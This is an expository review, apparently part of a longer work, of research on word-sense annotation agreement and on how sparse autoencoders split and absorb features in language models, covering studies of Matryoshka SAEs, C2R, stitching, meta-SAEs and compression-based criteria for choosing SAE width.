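When a word's senses are broader, there are fewer of them, so annotators might agree more simply because six senses are easier to keep in mind than fifteen. Brown and colleagues tried to separate the effect of broader senses from the effect of having fewer of them, using 40 verbs and about 70 sentences for each.

| Senses offered | Average number | Raw agreement |
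|---|---|---|
| All WordNet senses of the verb | 14.6 | 56% |
| Only the WordNet senses inside one OntoNotes group | 5.6 | 53% |
| OntoNotes senses | 6.2 | 91% |

For the middle row, they took the 35 sentences in which the verb had its most common OntoNotes sense, and offered annotators only the WordNet senses that made up that group. On the same 35 sentences, annotators with the full WordNet list agreed 59% of the time. The difference from 53% was not statistically significant, and it was in the wrong direction for anyone who thought that shorter lists would help. The OntoNotes list was about as short as the restricted one, but agreement was 38 points higher. (Their regression puts the effect at 19 points, about half the raw gap, possibly because of how they coded the two conditions.)

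These are raw percentages, but chance agreement cannot explain the gap. A typical verb had its most common OntoNotes sense in about half of its sentences, so chance agreement was probably not much above 50%. With 91% raw agreement, that gives a kappa of about 0.8. Kappa for the WordNet senses can't have been higher than 0.56.

The experiment has two weaknesses. OntoNotes senses are broader than WordNet's, but linguists had also revised them until annotators agreed, so a high score was close to guaranteed. Equally broad senses chosen without that check would probably have scored lower, as Palmer and colleagues' random groups did. The restricted list left out only senses that didn't fit the sentences, so the result shows that removing obviously wrong options doesn't help, but the number of senses may still matter in other cases.

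Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues (2010), in *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, also found that the number of senses explained little of the variation in agreement. Five or six trained students tagged 100 sentences for each of ten words with WordNet senses. Passonneau and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does and works for more than two annotators. Alpha ranged from 0.68 for the noun "time", which has ten senses, to 0.37 for the verbs "know" and "say", which have eleven. "Quiet" has only six senses and scored 0.49. The correlation between alpha and the number of senses was weak (−0.38), but with only ten words this estimate is very uncertain, and a fairly strong effect could have gone undetected.

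They attributed the variation to the meanings of the words, the contexts and the annotators. The adjective "long" shows an annotator's influence. One student, who had joined late, kept marking phrases such as "in the long term" as fixed expressions with a sense of their own. Excluding that student raised alpha for "long" from 0.67 to 0.80 without any merging of senses.

The two studies are mostly compatible. Passonneau and colleagues used WordNet throughout, so their results can't show whether broader senses would have raised agreement. Brown and colleagues compared averages over 40 verbs, so agreement could still vary widely from word to word. If the senses of "know" are closer together than those of "time", then part of that variation also comes from how finely the senses are divided.

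Passonneau and colleagues tried to test this last idea by calculating what share of each word's pairs of senses were unusually similar. They reported a modest positive correlation (0.59) between this share and agreement, so words with a larger share of similar pairs tended to have higher agreement, the opposite of what they had expected. But they defined "unusually similar" separately for each word, so the measure may not be a good guide to whether one word's senses are closer together than another's.

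This makes Palmer and colleagues' explanation of the Senseval-2 verbs less convincing. A verb with 16 senses probably has several that mean almost the same thing, and annotators may disagree because of those overlaps rather than because the list is long.

### Rating every sense

All these studies made annotators choose one sense, even when two fit. In "planting, harvesting and marketing onions", for example, an onion is both a plant and a food. Annotators who choose different senses there count as disagreeing, although they may understand the phrase the same way.

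In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013) had annotators rate how well each dictionary sense of a word applied to a given use, so an annotator could rate both senses highly in the onion example. In a separate task, annotators rated how similar two uses of a word were, without seeing a list of senses. Several people rated each item, and Erk and colleagues kept all the ratings instead of settling on one answer.

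An earlier paper, *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages* (Erk et al., 2009), compared this approach with the usual "winner takes all" tagging. The ratings correlated with older tags for the same kind of material, so annotators had not abandoned the dictionary's distinctions. But Erk and colleagues concluded that the way annotators used the senses weakened the case for clear boundaries between them. *Graded Word Sense Assignment* (Erk and McCarthy, 2009) used the same kind of ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Annotators often used the middle of the scale and often rated more than one sense highly.

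People can make these ratings fairly consistently. *Measuring Word Meaning in Context* reports good agreement for both tasks. *What Do Graded Decisions Tell Us about Verb Uses* found slightly better agreement when annotators rated patterns from a verb-pattern dictionary than an earlier study had found with a traditional dictionary. But such results are hard to compare with kappa, because researchers usually measure agreement on ratings as a correlation. Two annotators can get a high correlation largely by giving the same low ratings to senses that plainly don't apply.

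Rating is also slow, because for a verb with 15 senses each annotator makes 15 judgments per sentence instead of one. But the ratings can show which senses people regularly rate alike, and an editor can then reconsider whether to keep them separate. Someone still has to write the senses that annotators rate, and so has to decide how finely to divide them.

### Language models and fine senses

Language models have improved quickly at this task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.5 on 400 items and a human expert scored 91.25. *Inspicio* (2026) reviews several studies from that period and notes that even the strongest models made mistakes on rare senses and on senses that depended on subtle features of the context.

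In mid-2026, Philippov and colleagues tested newer models on 4,861 items. For each item, the model was given a word in context and all its WordNet senses, and had to pick the one that fit. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got about 95% right. When the researchers merged the senses into broader ones and rescored the same answers, all three scored almost 99%.

Some of the apparent progress came from correcting the answer key. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original key, 91.8% against a version other researchers corrected in 2022, and 95.6% against Philippov and colleagues' own version. Three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 items for that last version and changed a label only if at least two of them chose the same new sense. The team picked items on which versions of GPT-5.5 gave answers that differed from the key, which favours that model. Still, the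 Claude and Gemini models gained about 3 points from the last round of corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, the three models averaged 66% with fine senses and 87% with broad ones. All three lexicographers chose the same fine sense for only 35.5% of the items they reviewed, and the same broad sense for 63.1%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, rose from 0.54 with fine senses to 0.74 with broad ones. Those values barely correct for chance, because they treat the senses of all the words as one long list. When the correction uses each item's own list of senses, kappa rises from 0.43 to 0.60.

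Merging senses in any way raises accuracy somewhat, because right answers stay right and some wrong ones become right. To measure this effect, Philippov and colleagues also merged senses at random, 1,000 times, into groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised accuracy on the hard items by nearly 10 points on average, compared with about 20 for the real groups. So about half the improvement came from having fewer options, and the rest came from merging senses that models and experts confuse.

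So fine senses now limit the best models mainly on the hardest items, where they also limit experts. With fine senses, models agreed with the lexicographers slightly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another (0.55 compared with 0.60). With broad senses, both figures were about 0.81. Philippov and most of the team work for Glite, which had designed the broad senses for its own learners' dictionary. With three public sets of broad senses, accuracy on the hard items was lower, at 78% to 81%, but still well above 66%.

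### Does high agreement show that the senses are real?

If a scheme gives each word only one sense, annotators agree perfectly but the scheme distinguishes none of the word's meanings, as the 96 words in Ng and colleagues' study illustrate. Less drastic merging can also lose information. In the worked example, the annotators placed 70 uses under A1 or A2 and agreed on 50 of them, compared with 35 expected by chance. Their kappa on those uses was 0.43, so they could partly tell the two senses apart. Merging the senses raised the overall kappa to 1.0 by discarding that information.

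Palmer and colleagues distinguished the senses people can tell apart from those a particular application needs. To see what their groups would lose in translation, they asked native speakers of four languages to translate "develop" in a range of sentences. Nearly all the Portuguese translations used the same verb, so even the groups were finer than necessary. German had two main choices, which cut across some of the groups. Chinese and Korean had almost as many translations as WordNet had senses. Annotators could therefore agree perfectly on the groups without recording the distinctions a Korean translator needs. Similarly, two people could agree that the latent in the first section is about "deception" without recording whether the model itself was lying.

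Annotators can also agree on a wrong answer. Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in another paper titled *OntoNotes*, used a disambiguation program to look for such cases in the OntoNotes annotations. Language models also make shared mistakes. When the three models in Philippov and colleagues' study labeled the hard items using broad senses, they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.93, much more than the lexicographers did. For "a 180-page negotiation text", all three models picked the discussion sense, while all three lexicographers picked the activity of negotiating.

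Brown and colleagues took consistently low agreement as a sign that the annotation scheme was inappropriate. Low agreement is a good reason not to tag such sentences with those senses, but it doesn't prove that the distinction between the senses is unreal. The lexicographers split over a sentence in which a scientist "says" something, because WordNet has separate senses for speaking aloud and for stating an opinion. Whether the scientist spoke or wrote the words is a matter of fact, but annotators can't tell from the sentence.

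High agreement is still evidence that annotators are responding to something in the text, because two people working independently are unlikely to reach a kappa of 0.8 otherwise. Carefully chosen groups also produced higher agreement than random ones, both for Palmer and colleagues' verbs and for Philippov and colleagues' hard items, so people could apply the remaining distinctions more easily than arbitrary ones. But different groups might have done just as well. Palmer and colleagues did not claim that theirs were correct in any absolute sense, and thought that others might prove equally useful or more so.

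## Why does one feature become several in a wider sparse autoencoder?

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on the same small language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together covered about the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

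One of the three features fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ASCII text, the plain characters of an ordinary English document. Nobody had been looking for that distinction, and the feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed how strongly it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row.

Narrower latents can also differ in their effects. The 512-latent SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. In the 16,384-latent SAE, a latent for "the" in machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for "the" in abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". But some narrow latents combine parts of several broader ones, so the latents don't form a strict hierarchy.

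In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced splits by matching each latent in a wider SAE to the latent with the most similar direction in a narrower one. They worked with embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text, here the abstract of a scientific paper. Automated labels better predicted when latents would fire in the smaller SAEs, which also had fewer latents active at a time. The researchers thought this was probably because coarser latents are easier to describe, much as annotators agree more on broader word senses.

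### Why training favours narrow latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the reconstruction error is the only one of the two terms in the training loss that is tied directly to the model's own behaviour. The other term, the penalty for firing, is lower for any arrangement of features with fewer or weaker firings, whether or not the model makes the same divisions.

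Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, and 5% of tokens have both. An SAE with one latent for A and one for B averages 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 active latents per token. An SAE with separate latents for A only, B only and both averages 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, so the sparsity penalty favours three latents although there are only two concepts. The reduction is smaller if the penalty also depends on how strongly each latent fires and how long its direction is. If A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, the combined direction has length √2, and the penalty falls from 0.20 to about 0.17.

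*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "red" and "triangle", which an SAE may represent with a single "red triangle" latent. In a narrow SAE, such a latent would have to replace one for some other concept, which would make reconstruction worse, but a wide SAE has enough latents for both.

Fewer latents also need to fire when one concept is a kind of another. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a general punctuation latent and a comma latent would both fire on each comma. If there are separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and no general one, only one latent has to fire on each mark. Each narrow latent's direction still includes the punctuation direction as a component, but no latent represents punctuation in general, even if that is the category the model uses.

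Once researchers have fixed an SAE's width, the training penalty applies only to latents that fire, and using another latent adds no penalty in itself. Training therefore doesn't create the pressure to combine meanings that a dictionary editor faces when short of space.

An SAE can therefore split a feature when there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, in which every point came from one of two round clusters. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best possible pair for every penalty weight up to about 7. In the language model GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found that a simple two-way distinction about position was spread over at least ten latents. Those latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no evident theme, and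 Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they play different roles. The base64 latents are more convincing as real distinctions because someone can say what each one responds to.

### Feature absorption

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a clean split as one in which several narrower latents together fire on roughly the same inputs as the broad latent, with almost no overlap among them. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover.

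In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified the problem in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words on which it fires, was 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short". Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fired instead.

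To test whether latent 1085 was representing "starts with S" in place of latent 6510, Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise a known property. The probe gave them a direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085's direction contained about a fifth as much of the probe's direction as latent 6510's did, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

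They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6. Zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction before zeroing the latent. For this word, the "short" latent was carrying the information that the word starts with S.

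Bussmann and colleagues found a similar case in a model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A latent like this comes to mean "all female names except Lily". *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes an attempt to make SAEs learn hierarchies, calls this gap a "hole" in the general latent.

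Word senses don't usually work this way. A dictionary can list a male-only sense of "dog" without removing male dogs from the general sense.

Chanin and colleagues consider absorption more harmful than ordinary splitting. Another Gemma SAE had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for a lowercase l, and anyone looking for L-words could easily find both. But someone who looks at latent 6510's strongest firings sees only S-words and has no reason to suspect an exception. A latent for deceptive behaviour could have the same kind of gap.

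### A two-latent construction

Shi and colleagues use a short construction, based on a proof by Chanin and colleagues, to show how absorption can lower the loss. Let $w_1$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $w_2$ the direction of a child feature, such as "short". The directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent occurs alone on a share $p_{10}$ of tokens and with the child on a share $p_{11}$. The child never occurs alone.

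The SAE has two latents, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. Latent 1 responds to $w_1 - \delta w_2$ and adds $w_1$ to the reconstruction. Latent 2 responds to $w_2$ and adds $w_2 + \delta w_1$.

| Features present | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 0 | $w_1$ |
| Parent and child | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1 = w_1 + w_2$ |

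The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. The average penalty is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta),$$

so it falls as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 1$, latent 1 is silent whenever the child is present, and latent 2 supplies both directions. If the parent occurs on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, then $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, and full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. This version of the penalty ignores the length of each latent's direction. Including it makes the reduction smaller, from 0.30 to about 0.27, but absorption still has the lower loss.

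Shi and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the best possible SAE absorbs. The construction compares only solutions of this form, and a different arrangement might have a lower loss than any of them. The construction also assumes perpendicular directions, features that always have strength 1, and an SAE without offsets.

Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on artificial data with four features, one occurring on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the result was absorption, meaning the common feature's latent did not fire when the rarer feature was present. When 5% of the rarer feature's occurrences were without the common one, absorption was only partial, and the common feature's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both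 were present.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes a different error, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents tends to mix correlated features together.

One experiment used an SAE with a single latent and data with a parent and a child feature. In one version, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on another 10%. A latent that points exactly along the parent's direction captures none of the child, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it towards the child, with about 0.3 units of child for each unit of parent, lowers the error to 0.07. The tilt adds a small error on the 30% of inputs with only the parent, but greatly reduces the error on the 10% with both. A heavier penalty on firing doesn't prevent this, because the child never occurs without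 the parent, so including it causes no extra firings. If two features tend to avoid each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

To look for hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones. A shift suggests that the old latents had been carrying part of what the new ones represent. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, every SAE showed some hedging, but it was much worse at 4,096 and below. In a separate case study, they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

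Widening an SAE worsens absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty, but reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error. Narrowing it has the opposite effect.

Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent isn't always a mistake. A model can itself merge correlated features, and an SAE that does the same describes the model accurately. Merging counts as an error in the artificial tests because their designers decided in advance that there were two features.

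### Counting splits with a sparse probe

Chanin and colleagues' absorption study also introduced a way to count splits. The researchers trained k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use only $k$ latents, to recognise words that start with a given letter, and raised $k$ from 1 to 15. If the F1 score rose by more than 0.03 when they allowed one more latent, they counted that latent as part of a split. The score jumped for L when the probe could use both the capital and the small-letter latent, but it hardly changed for N.

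They then looked for absorption among the words that an ordinary probe recognised but on which all the counted latents were silent. For each of these words, they measured how much every other latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They recorded absorption if the most influential latent met two conditions:

- its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular;
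- its effect was larger than that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the ordinary probe got right.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. No single latent recognised first letters as well as the ordinary probe.

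These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspecting the data. Where they could see a split, F1 had risen by 0.05 to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.03 caught those cases, but 0.08 would have missed some. The same threshold affects the absorption rate. If the lowercase latent for L had fallen just short of it, the words that latent covers would have counted as missed, and the latent could then have counted as absorbing them. The same pair of latents can therefore appear as a harmless split or as absorption, depending on the threshold.

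Shi and colleagues note that nobody has reported how often the test finds absorption where there is none. Chanin and colleagues think the test undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the general latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. First letters are convenient to test because everyone agrees which words start with S. The measured rates may not carry over to features like "deception", which have no such agreed list of words.

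### Training methods that reduce splitting and absorption

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations several times, using more latents each time. In their main experiment, it used only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If a latent for female names is in the smallest group and the "Lily" latent is in a later one, the smallest group's reconstruction would get worse if only the later latent fired on "Lily".

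With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for Batch TopK, a standard design that keeps the strongest firings across a batch of tokens. It needed one latent per first letter, compared with about three for Batch TopK. But it explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Shi and colleagues also point out that the method imposes a hierarchy, so finding broad and narrow latents does not show that the model has that hierarchy.

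A Matryoshka SAE is also more prone to hedging because its inner groups are effectively narrow SAEs. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This version did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including the number of splits, but it didn't eliminate either error.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, change the penalty instead of the structure. They argue that splitting and absorption arise because the usual penalty is calculated separately for each token, so nothing encourages an SAE to use the same latent for the same concept across tokens. Suppose a concept occurs on 100 tokens, always with strength 1. The usual penalty is 100 whether one latent fires on all of them or two latents fire on 50 each. C2R adds a second penalty for each latent, equal to the square root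 of the sum of its squared firings. This comes to √100 = 10 for one latent and 2 × √50, or about 14, for two. The method compares each latent with the one whose direction is most similar and scales the added penalty by that similarity, so unrelated latents are hardly affected.

Jin and colleagues trained each type of SAE five times on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and about 100 active per token. They also tested OrtSAE, an earlier method that discourages latents from having similar directions. The output score measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions when it replaces the real activations. The best possible score is 1.

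| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |

C2R cut absorption by about two-thirds without making the output score worse. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but a slightly lower output score. The evidence on splitting is much weaker. The figures of 1.10 and 1.04 latents per letter correspond to between 28 and 29 latents and 27 latents across the 26 letters, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. On the larger model Qwen3-8B, all four methods had the same number of latents per letter. Absorption on that model was below 1% even with Batch TopK, so there was little absorption to reduce.

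Automated labels scored 0.931 on average with both Batch TopK and C2R. A large drop in absorption therefore made no visible difference to how well the labels predicted firings, which suggests that such scores are poor at detecting the gaps.

C2R has some drawbacks. It raised the share of latents that never fire from 0.06% to 0.90%. Doubling the strength of the new penalty reduced absorption further but lowered the output score to 0.952. The mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs the researchers checked.

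Jin and colleagues treat splitting as a fault because it hides the general concept and uses up latents on variations of it, but they also acknowledge that the method may suppress real distinctions between features with similar directions. Bricken and colleagues' three base64 latents had similar directions, and one of them showed that the model distinguishes encoded text from other data. A penalty that merged those latents would reduce the number of splits but lose that finding.

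## Is there a correct number of features?

Calling a split an error assumes that there is a right way to divide a model's features and that the SAE has missed it. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a wide enough SAE might find a model's "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that a list of such features would have to be unique, with no rival versions; complete, leaving nothing out; and atomic, with no unit that breaks down into smaller ones. They called units that meet all three conditions canonical and concluded that SAEs don't find them.

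### SAE stitching

A wider SAE can use its extra latents to represent information that a narrower one missed, or to divide more finely what the narrower one already covered. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell these apart. They copy a latent from the wider SAE into the narrower one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has supplied missing information, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information and is now adding it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

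Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they classified latents by direction instead. In GPT-2 small, latents tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7, so they counted those as novel. For Gemma-2-2B, the best threshold was 0.4.

In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the wider one (43%) were novel. Adding them all to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and the nearest latents in the narrower SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent fires than on other text, while the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher.

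The other 879 latents had counterparts in the narrower SAE, so the researchers had to remove those counterparts before adding the new latents. These swaps usually reduced the number of latents active at once. Some of the wider SAE's latents resembled several of the narrower SAE's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

The novel latents show that narrow SAEs are incomplete, but there could still be one true list of features, because an SAE with only 768 latents is bound to miss some. Two SAEs of the same width also matched on 94% of their latents, as one would hope if such a list existed. The latents that seem to combine several others are a bigger problem for this view, because they suggest that a wider SAE doesn't simply add entries to the list.

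### Meta-SAEs

Every latent adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on those directions instead of on the model's activations, and it expresses each latent as a sum of a few meta-latents. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

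To check whether these breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of one latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents the labels described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents. For example, the labels "scientist" and "German" are enough to tell a latent for Einstein from one for rugby, but not from one for Max Planck.

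The meta-latents accounted for 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. The remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein, in which case the Einstein latent is partly a combination and partly a unit of its own. Still, the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so the wide SAE's latents do seem to have the narrower one's as components.

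Someone also has to choose a meta-SAE's width. A meta-SAE can show that a latent breaks down further, but not where to stop dividing it. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods identify neither the canonical units nor the best width, and that they studied only two models and no very wide SAEs. They recommend trying several widths for each task. When they used single latents to recognise known properties of text in eight datasets, the effect of width varied across datasets.

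### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule for deciding when a finer division is worth having. Suppose someone wants to send a model's activations to a friend who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, the sender has to state which latents fired and how strongly. The best SAE, on this view, is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping the reconstruction error within a chosen limit. A rough upper limit on the number of bits per token is

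$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 F),$$

where $L_0$ is the average number of active latents, $B$ is the number of bits used for each strength, and $F$ is the SAE width. A wider SAE may need fewer firings, but each firing takes more bits to identify.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. An SAE could instead have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one latent would fire for each text, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits, and adding 7 for its strength gives 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The ordinary SAE has the shortest message of the three, but the comparison favors it because its reconstruction loses about 7% of the variation and the others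 lose nothing.

The same idea can be applied to a single split. If a latent is either on or off, and fires on a share $p$ of tokens, then stating whether it fired takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Take again the concepts A and B, which each occur on 10% of tokens, and compare one latent for each with three latents for A only, B only and both.

| Tokens with both A and B | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
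|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 | 3 × H(0.05) = 0.859 |
| 1% | 2 × H(0.10) = 0.938 | 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 |

Splitting A and B into three latents saves bits when they often occur together. It takes more bits when they occur together on 1% of tokens, the rate expected if they were unrelated. The break-even point is about 2.5%. A penalty on the number of firings would favour three latents in both cases.

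The result assumes, among other things, that strength doesn't matter. Suppose instead that each firing also needs 7 bits for its strength, and that A and B always fire equally strongly when they occur together. In the 1% case, three latents then save 0.07 bits on strengths, which is more than the extra 0.016 bits, so splitting is better. If the two strengths vary independently, a single latent for "both" can't record them, and the reconstruction gets worse.

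Another assumption is that the sender encodes each latent separately. Two latents and three latents distinguish the same four situations, so the best code for all the latents together would take the same number of bits either way. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume separate coding because people need to be able to understand each latent without keeping track of all the others.

The coding scheme also determines whether the criterion favours absorption. In the earlier example, "starts with S" occurs on 25% of tokens and "short" on 5%. With full absorption, the general latent fires on only 20%, and coding the two latents separately takes H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.008 bits. If the general latent fires on all 25%, separate coding takes 1.098 bits, so it favours absorption. But "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so a nested code can record whether "short" fired only when the general latent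 has fired. That takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) = 0.992 bits, fewer than either of the other two. Ayonrinde and colleagues make this argument with animals and birds, and show that the nested code always takes fewer bits than the absorbed version.

How finely to divide features also depends on the training text. Red triangles are more common in geometry lessons than in news reports, so a "red triangle" latent might be worth having in an SAE trained on geometry lessons but not in one trained on news. A dictionary for music journalists listed "handbag" as a style of music for a similar reason.

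Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments, and sparser, wider ones had latents for nearly whole digits. The criterion picked out units that people find natural, which is encouraging. But the researchers had to fix the permitted error and the precision first, and a network may not divide its information in the way that is shortest to transmit.

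### Matryoshka SAEs

A nested code keeps the broad feature and the narrow one. Matryoshka SAEs, which the previous section introduced, aim to do the same. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors at each of the nested widths:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $M$ is the set of widths. (There is also a small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent.)

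Besides the large drop in absorption, Bussmann and colleagues reported better probing results. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the language of a text, they trained a classifier on the single most relevant latent. Matryoshka SAEs did better than Batch TopK SAEs at every sparsity level, and better than all the other designs when few latents were active. They also isolated concepts better. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which profession and gender went together, then removed the gender latents to see whether it could still recognise the profession.

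The Matryoshka reconstruction was slightly less accurate than the standard one. When more latents were active, it degraded the language model's predictions no more than the standard one did.

Bussmann, a joint first author of the paper on stitching, also repeated the meta-SAE test with these colleagues. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in a Batch TopK SAE's directions but only 42% in a Matryoshka SAE's, so the Matryoshka latents shared less with one another. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the faults of wide SAEs come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental.

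That conclusion seems right about absorption, but the results don't show that Matryoshka SAEs find the correct units. The results depend on the nested widths, which the researchers choose. Using three groups instead of five increased absorption. Using ten reduced it slightly but made the model's predictions and the automated labels worse. The researchers also tested SAEs on a model trained to play chess, where people can list the relevant facts about the board in advance. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those facts about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and somewhat worse when many were.

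Evidence is mixed on whether Matryoshka latents are easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues found automated labels about as accurate for them as for Batch TopK latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary ones cut down to their most active latents, and found that the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations better but were less interpretable. Their inner latents were easier to interpret than their outer ones, with the correlation between real firings and those a language model predicted from the labels averaging 0.74 for the innermost group and 0.57 for the outermost. Peter and Søgaard trained on a tenth as much text as Bussmann and colleagues, which might explain some of the difference between their findings.

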